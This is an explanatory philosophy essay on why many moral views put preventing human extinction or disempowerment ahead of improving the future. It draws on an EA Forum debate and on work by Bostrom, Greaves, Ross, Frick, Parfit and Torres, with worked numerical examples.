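# Why many moral views put avoiding extinction or disempowerment before creating a better future

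## The claim and the terms it uses

People with very different ideas of a good future tend to agree that humanity should not die out or permanently lose the power to decide what happens to it. This agreement matters to anyone deciding whether to use their money or career to make extinction less likely or to make the future better assuming humanity survives, because the two aims compete for the same people and funds.

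In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (whose members try to do the most good with limited resources), spent a week discussing that choice. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked users whether the next willing person or funder does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by raising the value of the futures in which we survive. On 17 March a user called niplav favored extinction work, arguing that under moral uncertainty "many moral perspectives care much more about averting downsides than producing upsides", and that extinction, unlike most misfortunes, cannot be undone. On 30 March another user, Sharmake, replied that there may be no single correct moral system, with the one a person arrives at depending on where that person began. Sharmake argued that many of these systems would still share the intermediate goal of avoiding extinction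 and disempowerment, since a morality whose adherents are dead or powerless loses out to its competitors.

niplav named no particular perspectives and gave no count, so the word "many" has to rest on what the reader already knows of moral theories. Sharmake accepted the pattern but changed its meaning. If survival is a step towards most goals, a person can put it first without thinking harms any weightier than benefits. Nor did Sharmake take the agreement to settle the vote. In a comment of 22 March Sharmake leaned towards improving the future, partly from doubt that the worlds in which we survive are worlds of very great value.

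The idea predates the thread. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued from a simplified utilitarianism, then considered several other outlooks, including respect for people's preferences, duties to pass on what our ancestors left us, and religious views of creation. He concluded that many of them also support preventing existential catastrophe, though they may differ considerably over how bad it would be and how much priority preventing it deserves.

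### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction, on the obvious definition, is the end of humanity, for example through an engineered virus that leaves no survivors. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) identifies two problems with this definition. First, humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so the worry must be about dying out early. Second, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or if a successor with the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans special replaces it. Greaves therefore refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

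The wider meaning caused problems in Tremlett's thread, where a footnote defined "our extinction" as the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth. William Kiely pointed out that, under that definition, it would not count as extinction if an AI killed every human and survived, and he ignored the footnote when voting. Tremlett considered changing the definition so that leaving the world to AI without consciousness or moral worth would count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question, and that people who disagree about what has value might then also disagree about what counts as extinction.

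Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) give an example that fits in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They place the worst of the damage at the takeover rather than the eruption. Two voters in the 2025 debate thought something like this was a large part of the danger from AI. Tejas Subramaniam expected many of the bad cases to leave some humans alive without power. Patrick Hoang put the chance of extinction from AI below 10 per cent and thought humans were more likely to become spectators.

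Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, put such outcomes on the "value of the future" side of the vote, because a world under an immortal dictator, or stuck forever in pre-industrial scarcity, is a bad future in which we survive. Sharmake's pairing of extinction with disempowerment therefore combines outcomes from both sides of the debate statement, so someone who fears both equally could have voted either way.

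The term "existential catastrophe" covers both. It means extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future, as when a nuclear war leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Bostrom's definition is close to this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord found a problem with it. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over but leaves a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, yet the takeover was plainly the sort of event one should try to prevent. They proposed defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

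Greaves makes the fraction exact. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for what it would be if an event C occurred, and E(X) for what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction; she mentions 90 per cent and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. If the future is worth 60 in expectation and extinction would reduce that to 0, then at 50 per cent any event that costs more than 30 qualifies. E(C) has to reflect what C would cause, and she sets aside what C would merely be evidence for. Otherwise the day on which people discovered that a dictatorship was permanent would count as a second catastrophe.

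This test works only for someone who already thinks extinction would be very bad. If we expect the future to be no better than an empty one, the right-hand side falls to zero and even the smallest loss passes. Greaves acknowledges this and leaves open what benchmark people with that outlook should use. Bostrom stipulates that every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe, even if it would be fairly benign under some theory of value, and he denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition.

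### The moral vocabulary

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a chief concern in at least some of today's most important decisions. A longtermist government might pay for defences against pandemics mainly for the sake of people born centuries from now. Sharmake's reply also referred to two terms from another user, quinn. Negative longtermism is concern for the long term that aims to prevent certain outcomes, above all extinction. Positive longtermism aims to bring about a very good future and counts mere survival as a failure.

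Something has terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else. A person who thinks humanity's continued existence is good in itself values survival terminally, while one who wants humanity to last so that people can finish the work of science values it instrumentally. The same person may value it in both ways. Bostrom calls terminal value "final value".

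On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. A world where ten billion people live happily and ten billion more live just as happily after them is therefore better than one that ends with the first ten billion. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. As an example, a user called Tax Geek wrote in Tremlett's thread that from an impartial standpoint it hardly matters whether humanity dies out in 500 years or in 600, because the people who might have lived in the extra century would never exist to miss it.

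There are views besides these two. David Mathers replied to Tax Geek that one can value new happy lives without accepting the total view. For instance, one can hold that each further happy life adds some value, but less than the one before. He added that even someone who sees no value in creating happy people has a reason to want some to exist in the future, because most people alive now probably hope that their family, their culture or humanity as a whole will have descendants. He said this reason falls well short of making extinction astronomically bad.

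Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about facts. Bostrom's example is an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect on anyone who matters morally. We may know every fact about the event and still not know whether biodiversity has value for its own sake. If we are sure the loss would not be good but unsure whether it would be bad, Bostrom thinks we have some reason to prefer that it not happen. This case is easy because the loss is not good under any of the moral views considered. Extinction is harder because some people think it might be for the best.

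### Upsides, downsides and the reference point

niplav's sentence leaves open what an upside or a downside is. Both words describe a distance from some starting point, and people can choose different ones. In the table below, which uses invented figures, the same four outcomes appear three times over, with a different outcome as zero in each column.

| Outcome | Zero = an empty world | Zero = the future we expect | Zero = the best future |
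|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadful future | −50 | −100 | −150 |
| Extinction (empty world) | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| The future we expect | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Flourishing future | +100 | +50 | 0 |

If we measure from an empty world, a flourishing future is an upside and extinction is no loss. If we measure from the future we expect, extinction is a downside of 50. If we measure from the best possible future, there are no upsides. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think Bostrom's definition measures from the best future, because it compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach. Failing to achieve something wonderful then counts as a catastrophe. They find this wording awkward. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is more natural to say that something good did not happen than that a disaster went on for billions of years.

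The choice of column makes no difference to anyone who only adds up value. In all three columns, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the future we expect is worth half a unit, and so is moving one point from the future we expect to a flourishing future.

Suppose someone counts every unit below zero twice, as a crude way of caring more about downsides. In the middle column, preventing extinction is then worth a whole unit and improving the future still only half. The two remain equal in the other columns, at half a unit each on the left and one unit each on the right. So the extra weight favours preventing extinction over improving the future in only one of the three cases. With the empty world as zero, replacing one point of the dreadful future with an empty world is worth a whole unit, twice as much as preventing extinction. niplav's argument therefore needs a further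 premise, which niplav did not state, that the moral perspectives in question treat extinction as a fall from something better.

The middle column is also less fixed than it looks, because what we expect depends on probabilities, which change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the word "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien and use it for an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Greaves uses a small model to show that a single question can involve a catastrophe, a eucatastrophe, or both. In a version with numbers invented for illustration, the future is worth 100 if some event S happens, 20 if it does not, and 0 if humanity dies out at once.

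If S has an even chance, the expected value is 60. S would raise this by 40 and its failure would lower it by 40, so making S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If S itself is unchanged but has a 95 per cent chance, the expected value is 96. S would then raise it by only 4, while its failure would lower it by 76, so people who take S for granted see a disaster to prevent and nothing to hope for. If S has a 5 per cent chance, the expected value is 24, which S would raise by 76 and its failure would lower by only 4.

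### Three claims in one

The exchange between niplav and Sharmake runs together three claims, any of which could be true while the others were false.

One concerns the content of morality and holds that harms count for more than benefits of the same size. This would be true if, on the correct moral view or on most of the plausible ones, preventing a given amount of suffering did more good than creating the same amount of happiness. Someone can accept this without favouring work to prevent extinction, as two voters in Tremlett's thread illustrate. Devin Kalish cared more about preventing the worst scenarios than about promoting the best, counted extinction among the things to prevent, and leaned slightly towards extinction work. Alistair Stewart also thought it more important to relieve suffering than to create happiness, but voted strongly the other way because he differed from Kalish on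 how bad extinction would be.

A different claim is that survival is a means to most ends. This would be true if most of what people value for its own sake could come about only while humanity, or someone who shares its values, exists and has some power to act. A person who believes this may weigh harms and benefits equally. The claim is limited to "most" ends because someone whose single aim is to reduce suffering may doubt that human survival serves it. Pascal Costa saw no point in perpetuating lives full of suffering, but became much less certain on reflecting that, without humans, no species would be left to fix moral problems. A user called JoA answered that humans might have such bad values that a future with them would be worse than one without them.

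The remaining claim is that preventing disaster is the easiest goal for people to share. It would be true if people with a wider range of values could accept this goal than could accept any particular plan for improving the future. Someone could believe this while thinking that all these people are mistaken about ethics. Tremlett gave it as one of two reasons for his vote, saying that most moral frameworks, though not all, recommend reducing extinction risk and that he knew of no other way of shaping the future with such wide support. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, asked whether there is one, as a sample question for a written discussion with the philosopher Will MacAskill and others. quinn prefers negative longtermism for a similar reason, seeing it as the better basis for coalitions.

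Wide agreement on avoiding extinction can also be a reason not to put more effort into it. In a comment, Parker Whitfill accepted that most people want to avoid extinction but argued that, because few people are longtermists, a longtermist can add more by making the future better. He later posted a counterargument to his own comment, that seeking out places where few others share one's aims is a way of defecting against people with other values.

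## How moral views come to weight harms above benefits

Philosophers have defended at least four ideas that could support niplav's claim about downsides and upsides. They concern what people may do to each other, whom to bring into existence, whose welfare counts most, and whether goodness has an upper limit. Someone can accept any one and reject the others.

### The duty not to harm

Several leading British philosophers of the early twentieth century thought that our only duty is to produce as much good as we can. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, replied that we have many duties, which he called "prima facie". Each settles what we ought to do unless something outweighs it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a prima facie duty to turn up, but may break the promise to help the victims of an accident.

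Ross's list of duties includes keeping promises, making amends, returning favours and improving other people's lives. The only negative duty on the list is not to injure others. Ross admitted that injuring people is also a way of failing to do them good, but he thought the duty not to injure was separate and "of a more stringent character". He wrote that we would not normally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. If harms and benefits of the same size weighed the same, killing one person to save another would be neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

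In a later book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) quotes, Ross made an exception to the duty for cases where the good "very substantially" outweighs the evil, but he gave no ratio.

All this concerns harms we ourselves cause. Almost all philosophers who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes decide what is right, hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. By contrast, someone who thinks only that harm is a greater evil than a lost benefit has as much reason to stop other people's violence as to avoid their own.

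James Rachels published the best-known objection to the distinction between doing and allowing harm in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the replies. Shelly Kagan argued that moral factors need not add up, so one that makes no difference in this case may make a large difference in others. Warren Quinn thought the example did not test the distinction, which concerns how much it takes to justify an act, because neither man had any justification. Similarly, the police need less reason than other people to enter your home without permission, but when they have no good reason,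 their break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's.

Another worry is that the distinction depends on wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. Of the people given this description, 72 per cent chose the certain plan. When the researchers told a second group that 400 people would die under the certain plan, only 22 per cent chose it. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the description affects which of the two they see. If our reluctance to do harm came from this, it would depend on which outcome we happened to treat as the baseline.

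Frances Kamm replied with a case in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom before poisonous snakes overrun the town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to kill that person. This suggests that a preference for avoiding losses cannot be the whole explanation, though it leaves the rest unexplained.

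A justification has proved difficult to find. If harming people is so bad, it seems odd to forbid harming one person when doing so would prevent someone else from harming two. David Phillips, a commentator on Ross, considers this a reason to drop the duty from Ross's list, and traces the special badness of harming to the vicious attitude of someone who wants to do it. Quinn's defence appeals to ownership. If others could injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that we could protect people's say over their bodies in other ways, for example by giving precedence to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to answer this objection. She argues that your body is truly yours only if others may not intrude on it and you are not always obliged to use it to help them.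 That requires both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it.

Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill raise a difficult objection for people concerned with the far future. Almost anything we do may eventually lead to harm that no one could have foreseen. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, it seems we should do as little as possible. Our acts may be just as likely to cause unforeseeable benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill argue that these don't offset the harms, because doing harm carries extra moral weight and doing good does not (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when an act raises someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. As far as we can tell, a trip to the shops does not do this to any future person, while burying nuclear waste badly might. If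 she is right, the strict duty not to harm applies to the far future only when we can foresee that an act raises someone's risk.

### Happy lives and miserable ones

Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would suffer so much that its life would not be worth living. Most people think it would be wrong to have the child. If the child would instead be happy, many people think the couple may choose whether to have it. Jan Narveson first discussed this pattern in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it the procreation asymmetry. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) states it as the claim that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a person just because their life would be worth living.

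Ordinary practice relies on the claim about happy lives, though it may sound callous. John Broome argued against the claim for almost fifteen years and admits that he still finds it appealing. He points out that the people we save by making roads safer will go on to have descendants, whose combined wellbeing will usually be far greater than their own. Yet we ignore the descendants' wellbeing when deciding whether to pay for a crash barrier. There is also a theoretical reason to want the claim to be true. If adding happy lives makes the world better, then enough people with lives barely worth living might make up for a loss to people who live very well, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

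It is hard to defend both the claim that we have no reason to create a happy child and the claim that we have reason not to create a miserable one, because the obvious explanation of each tends to undermine the other. The first might be explained by the fact that nobody misses out if the happy child is never created. But nobody is spared if the miserable child is never created, so the same reasoning would also suggest that we have no reason to avoid creating that child. The second might be explained by the fact that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it. But a happy life is good for the person who lives it, and we normally have some reason to do what is good for people.

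One way to defend the asymmetry is to ask who would have a complaint. A miserable child could complain to its parents, while a happy child who never exists cannot complain to anyone. This explains both halves, but it faces what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with a painful illness whose life is still worth living, or wait a few months and have a different, healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because this child would never have existed if she had waited. Frick regards this problem as one of the biggest obstacles to defending the asymmetry.

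Every life contains some pain. If a child's pain counts against having it and its happiness counts for nothing, it is always wrong to have children. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the asymmetry must claim that happiness can make up for the pain within a life but is never a reason to start one.

In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, Frick (2020) blames these difficulties on the assumption that wellbeing is something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He thinks our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existing, and he compares having children to making promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises merely so that we can keep them. If we know we would break a promise, though, we have a reason not to make it.

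People can comply with the rule "if you make a promise, keep it" either by keeping their promises or by making none. Similarly, parents of a happy child and people without children both comply with the rule "if you create a person, make sure their life is worth living", and only someone who creates a miserable child breaks it.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise this account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but still consider it more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promising fails, and that we cannot derive the claim about happy lives from the idea that we help people for their own sake. A critic can add that making fewer promises need not leave anyone worse off, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. Aaron has not given up on the asymmetry, however. In *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the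 Non-Identity Problem*, Aaron (2023) proposes another way to explain both puzzles together, though the title suggests that this theory still has problems.

Some people hold a weaker version of this view, that creating happy people is worth something but much less than preventing misery. Melchin (2021) takes this position in *Why I am probably not a longtermist* and is not much troubled by the thought that humanity might never spread to the stars. The weaker version is easier to defend, because its supporters don't need to explain why the happiness of a life gives us no reason at all to create it. But they must say how much less happy lives count, and unless they limit the total value of those lives, a large enough number will outweigh any given amount of misery.

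### Suffering and the worse off

In the notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued for giving priority to reducing suffering. He saw no moral symmetry between pain and pleasure, above all because he thought one person's pleasure cannot make up for another person's pain. He proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for everyone rather than the greatest happiness, so a government that followed his advice would treat chronic pain before building concert halls.

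R. N. Smart gave this idea its usual name and its standard objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart describes a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer to some extent before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it.

Popper was not committed to this, because he treated the relief of suffering as one principle among several, alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny. Anyone who also accepts Ross's duty not to harm can forbid the ruler to kill. But that duty only restrains the ruler. It doesn't change the judgement that an empty world would be better, so a painless natural disaster that emptied the world would still count as a good thing.

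Another reply gives suffering extra weight but not absolute priority. Suppose each unit of suffering counts as much as three units of happiness. A world with 90 units of happiness and 20 of suffering then scores 90 − 60 = 30, which is better than an empty world's zero, so the ruler should not use the weapon. If suffering rises to 40 units, the score is 90 − 120 = −30 and Smart's conclusion returns. This second world would score 50 with equal weights, so the extra weight is what makes its score negative. Even with equal weights, a world with more suffering than happiness scores less than an empty one. People who hold the total view can therefore use Smart's objection only if they are confident that there is more happiness than suffering.

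Prioritarians extend the extra weight from suffering to low welfare in general. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991) gives the best-known statement of their view, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A simple version adds up the square roots of each person's lifetime wellbeing. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then adds √4 − √1 = 1, and raising someone from 100 to 121 also adds √121 − √100 = 1, so a gain of 3 units for the badly off person counts as much as a gain of 21 for the well-off one.

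The same rule makes losses weigh more than gains of the same size. For someone at 100, gaining 21 units adds 1 and losing 21 subtracts about 1.11. For someone at 4, gaining 3 adds about 0.65 and losing 3 subtracts 1. This difference comes from where people start, without any assumption that harms are special. It almost disappears for small changes in the lives of well-off people.

Prioritarianism looks least attractive when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient has an even chance of ending up at 1 or at 100, and must choose in advance between a treatment that adds 3 units in the bad case and one that adds 20 in the good case. The second treatment is the better bet for the patient, with an average gain of 10 against 1.5. But the square-root rule favours the first, because √4 − √1 is 1 and √120 − √100 is only about 0.95, even though there is nobody else to whom the patient could be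 unfair.

Parfit's comparison with altitude suggests a reply. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe because of the altitude, and would even if no one were lower down. Similarly, on his account, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of how badly off that person is, whether or not anyone else is better off. This reply shows that prioritarians are consistent, but it may not persuade the patient.

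### A ceiling on value

The last idea has nothing to do with harm as such. If goodness has an upper limit, then the better things already are, the less any further improvement can add. A good world therefore has more to lose than to gain. A simple formula with this property is

V = 1 − e^(−x),

where x is the total amount of wellbeing and V is how good the world is. V is 0 when x is 0, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. Going from 0 to 3 adds 0.95. Going from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05, although wellbeing grows by the same amount.

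*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the intuition with a future called "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. The choice is between a guarantee of this future and a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction in the near future and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better.

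Forethought thinks that, according to common sense, no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. Someone who simply adds up wellbeing has to disagree, because on that view a future more than a thousand times as large would justify it. On the formula above, if common-sense utopia has x = 3, keeping it is worth 0.95 and the gamble can never be worth more than 0.001.

Forethought nevertheless sees serious problems with a ceiling. If what matters is the total across all times and places, what we should do today may depend on how well life went in ancient societies or on whether there are aliens, which Forethought finds absurd. And if there are enough happy aliens, anything we do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a smooth curve is almost straight, so people who believe in a ceiling would act much as if there were none.

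How much this matters depends on the curve. With V = x/(1 + x), which also approaches 1 without reaching it, the first 3 units of wellbeing, starting from 0, are worth seven times as much as the next 3. If there are already 300 units elsewhere in the universe, the first 3 added are worth only 2 per cent more than the next 3. With V = 1 − e^(−x), the first 3 are worth about twenty times as much as the next 3 whatever the background, because the background shrinks both gains by the same factor. Someone who believes in a ceiling can therefore avoid the objection by choosing the exponential curve.

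That choice makes badness grow very quickly below zero. On the exponential curve, falling from 0 to −3 lowers value by 19, and falling from −3 to −6 lowers it by another 383. Forethought agrees that badness should have no limit, but thinks it grows much more slowly. It imagines a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. We could let this happen, or build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or produce ten times as many victims. A utopia ten times as large may be far less than ten times as good, but Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large would be ten times as bad. If so, we should take the gamble only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten.

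On the exponential curve, doubling the total suffering from 3 units to 6 makes things about twenty-one times as bad, which is hard to believe. A curve that bends above zero but is straight below it would fit both intuitions, but then the aliens and the ancient societies would matter again. Forethought points out that on any view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad, the worst futures can be so much worse than the best are good that even a tiny chance of them could make human survival bad in expectation.

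### Safety or size

These ideas lead to different choices. Imagine a happy civilisation with a 10 per cent chance of painless extinction. It can either remove the risk or settle enough planets to hold a hundred times as many equally happy people.

Ross's duty not to harm restricts how the civilisation may carry out either project, but gives no reason to prefer one over the other. For example, the civilisation may not test dangerous rockets over inhabited towns unless the good at stake is far greater than the injuries. On the procreation asymmetry, the happiness of people who would not otherwise exist is no reason to settle the planets or to prevent a collapse, though people already alive could still lose their own lives in a collapse. A negative utilitarian also gives no weight to happy lives that never begin, and chooses whichever project would leave less suffering.

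Whether prioritarians should favor settling the planets depends on whom they count. Those who count only people who will exist anyway can ignore the extra settlers. Those who add up the square root of each person's wellbeing, over everyone who ever lives, should favor settlement because a hundred times as many people produces a hundred times the value.

Only a ceiling on value directly favours securing what the civilisation has over making it larger. If the civilisation stands at x = 3 on the exponential curve and a collapse would leave it at 0, removing the risk adds 0.095 in expectation. Settling other planets adds at most 0.045, however many there are. For someone who simply adds up wellbeing, removing the risk adds 0.3 and settling adds about 267.

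## What extinction costs on different moral views

A painless collapse is a useful example because it leaves little to debate except the loss of the future. A real extinction would probably be very painful, and it would kill about eight billion people. But Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die whether or not humanity survives, many of them horribly and prematurely. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody outlives those who die. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters and why.

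Extinction involves at least three losses. People who are alive suffer and die early. The people who would have lived later are never born. Humanity also ends, along with what only people keep going, such as languages, religions, scientific research and family traditions.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on extinction by what people think of a world without humans, apart from how it came about. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss. On pro-extinction views, a world without humans would be better than one in which they continue to exist, however bad the process of going extinct. Almost everyone in all three camps accepts that extinction would be bad to the extent that it made people suffer or killed them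 against their will, but this agreement applies equally to a disaster that kills a few million people and leaves everyone else alive.

These views disagree when extinction involves no early deaths. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. A pro-extinctionist would welcome this, and someone with an equivalence view would have no objection. Jan Narveson accepted this in 1967 and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

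### Eight billion deaths and ten quadrillion lives

Sidgwick's verdict follows from the total view, provided that future lives would be good. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10^16, or ten quadrillion, as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. Suppose for simplicity that these lives would all be about as good as a good life today, and that each death costs one whole life. Extinction then costs

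8 × 10^9 + 10^16 lives.

The deaths make up less than one ten-thousandth of one per cent of this.

Someone who thinks harms matter far more than missed benefits might count each death a thousand times. The deaths would then come to 8 × 10^12, which raises the total loss by less than 0.1 per cent. Counting each death once and leaving out the future lives reduces the loss to 8 × 10^9, which is about 1.25 million times smaller.

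The exact ratio depends on the estimate of future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and 100-year lifespans, there would be 500 trillion more people. On that figure, leaving out future lives makes the loss about 62,500 times smaller. Torres reports that some longtermists estimate 10^58 or more future people by including digital people in computer simulations spread across the universe. A higher estimate won't persuade someone who gives these lives no weight.

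This is a problem for anyone who hopes to argue that preventing extinction comes first because harms matter more than benefits. On the total view, extinction is so much worse than other disasters because of the good lives it prevents. If those lives are missed benefits, anyone who discounts missed benefits discounts nearly the whole case for putting extinction first. Suppose they count for a thousandth of what they would on the total view. The loss from extinction then falls from about 10^16 to about 10^13. That is still more than a thousand times the loss from the deaths alone, but pain that someone could relieve today keeps its full weight, so relieving it becomes a thousand times more important relative to preventing extinction.

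niplav could reply that the missing lives are a loss and no mere missed benefit, because we expected them. This takes the future we expect as the zero point, as niplav's argument requires. But people who will never exist have not lost anything, and neither have the dead, so niplav would still have to explain whose loss it is or why it need not be anyone's.

### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit's best-known argument about extinction compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only a war that kills everyone destroys all the value that might have come later. It seems natural to think instead that the biggest difference is between peace and either war.

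If eight billion people are alive and 10^16 more are to come, a war that kills 99 per cent of those alive kills 7.92 billion people. Killing the remaining 80 million also prevents the 10^16 future lives, so on the total view it is about 1.26 million times worse than killing the first 99 per cent. On an equivalence view, only the deaths count, so killing the first 99 per cent is 99 times worse than killing the last 1 per cent.

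These sums assume that the survivors recover. Suppose instead that they have a chance p of rebuilding and reaching the same great future, and will otherwise achieve nothing of value. The expected loss from a war that leaves survivors is then about (1 − p) × 10^16 lives, and killing the survivors adds about p × 10^16. If p is 90 per cent, killing the survivors is nine times as bad as the war itself. If p is 50 per cent, the two are about equally bad, and if p is lower, the war causes most of the loss. How much worse extinction is than near-extinction therefore depends on the chance of recovery as well as on ethics.

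People can also share Parfit's ranking without accepting the total view. Torres cites Parfit among those who count the loss of science, the arts and morality as well as the loss of wellbeing. Someone who cares mainly about science, the arts and morality would agree that killing the last one per cent is by far the worst step, but might not care whether the future holds a billion people or ten quadrillion.

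### What the living stand to lose

On a person-affecting view, the ten quadrillion future lives don't count, because nobody is worse off for never having existed, but the eight billion deaths still do. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation on the total view, and 8,000 if only people alive today count. Saving 8,000 lives may well justify the cost, but the programme then has to compete with ordinary ways of saving lives, such as handing out mosquito nets.

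Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Part of the argument is that we can't grasp how bad it would be. We feel the difference between three deaths and four, but not the difference one death makes among two million. Torres suggests breaking large numbers into smaller ones, such as treating a million deaths as a hundred thousand deaths, plus another hundred thousand, and so on.

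Dying out may also hurt in ways that other disasters do not. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and they would lose that comfort if they knew it was. Mary Shelley described this in the novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic and is left lonely.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if we knew humanity was about to end, many of us would despair and lose our emotional attachment to much of what gives our lives value. Someone working on a treatment that will take fifty years to develop, for example, is counting on there being patients to use it. If Scheffler is right, people alive now depend on people they will never meet, so even someone who cares only about the living has some reason to want humanity to continue. But this reason can't make up for the future lives that a person-affecting view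 leaves out. Extinction without warning would give nobody time to despair, and even if despair ruined the life of everyone alive today, the loss would be eight billion lives rather than ten quadrillion.

If extinction were so sudden that nobody foresaw it or felt anything, then on an equivalence view it would be bad only if death harms the person who dies. Epicurus denied that it does. Most of us think that a person killed in their sleep is harmed by losing the years they would have lived, and on that assumption instant extinction would still be a disaster for eight billion people.

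T. M. Scanlon's contractualism leads to similar conclusions. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In a passage that Torres quotes, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it affected existing people's interests only in ways they had agreed to, so the extinction would not be wrong. She therefore counts pain, early death and psychological trauma as objections to extinction, but not the loss of future lives or civilisation. On her account, killing everyone is plainly wrong because every victim could object to a principle that allowed it, but universal childlessness is permissible if people freely choose it and can bear the consequences.

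Critics can ask why only people who exist may object. The idea of reasonable rejection doesn't by itself settle whether a possible person with a life worth living has a claim to be born. But accepting such claims would mean, uncomfortably, that a couple who preferred not to have children would owe a justification to each of the many children they might have had.

Person-affecting views and contractualism can both support expensive defences against pandemics and nuclear war. But apart from the extra despair that extinction would cause, neither gives us more reason to prevent the deaths of the last million people than those of any other million.

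### Humanity as something worth keeping

Someone who sees no reason to create happy people may still feel that it would be dreadful if the last couple on Earth died childless in peaceful old age. Johann Frick's view could explain this feeling. He compares having children to making promises to argue that we have no reason to create people merely because they would be happy. But in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that we have reason to make sure humanity lasts because it has value for its own sake, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do, and not because this would maximise the number of happy lives. On his view, responding properly to something with that kind of value requires being disposed to ensure that it survives.

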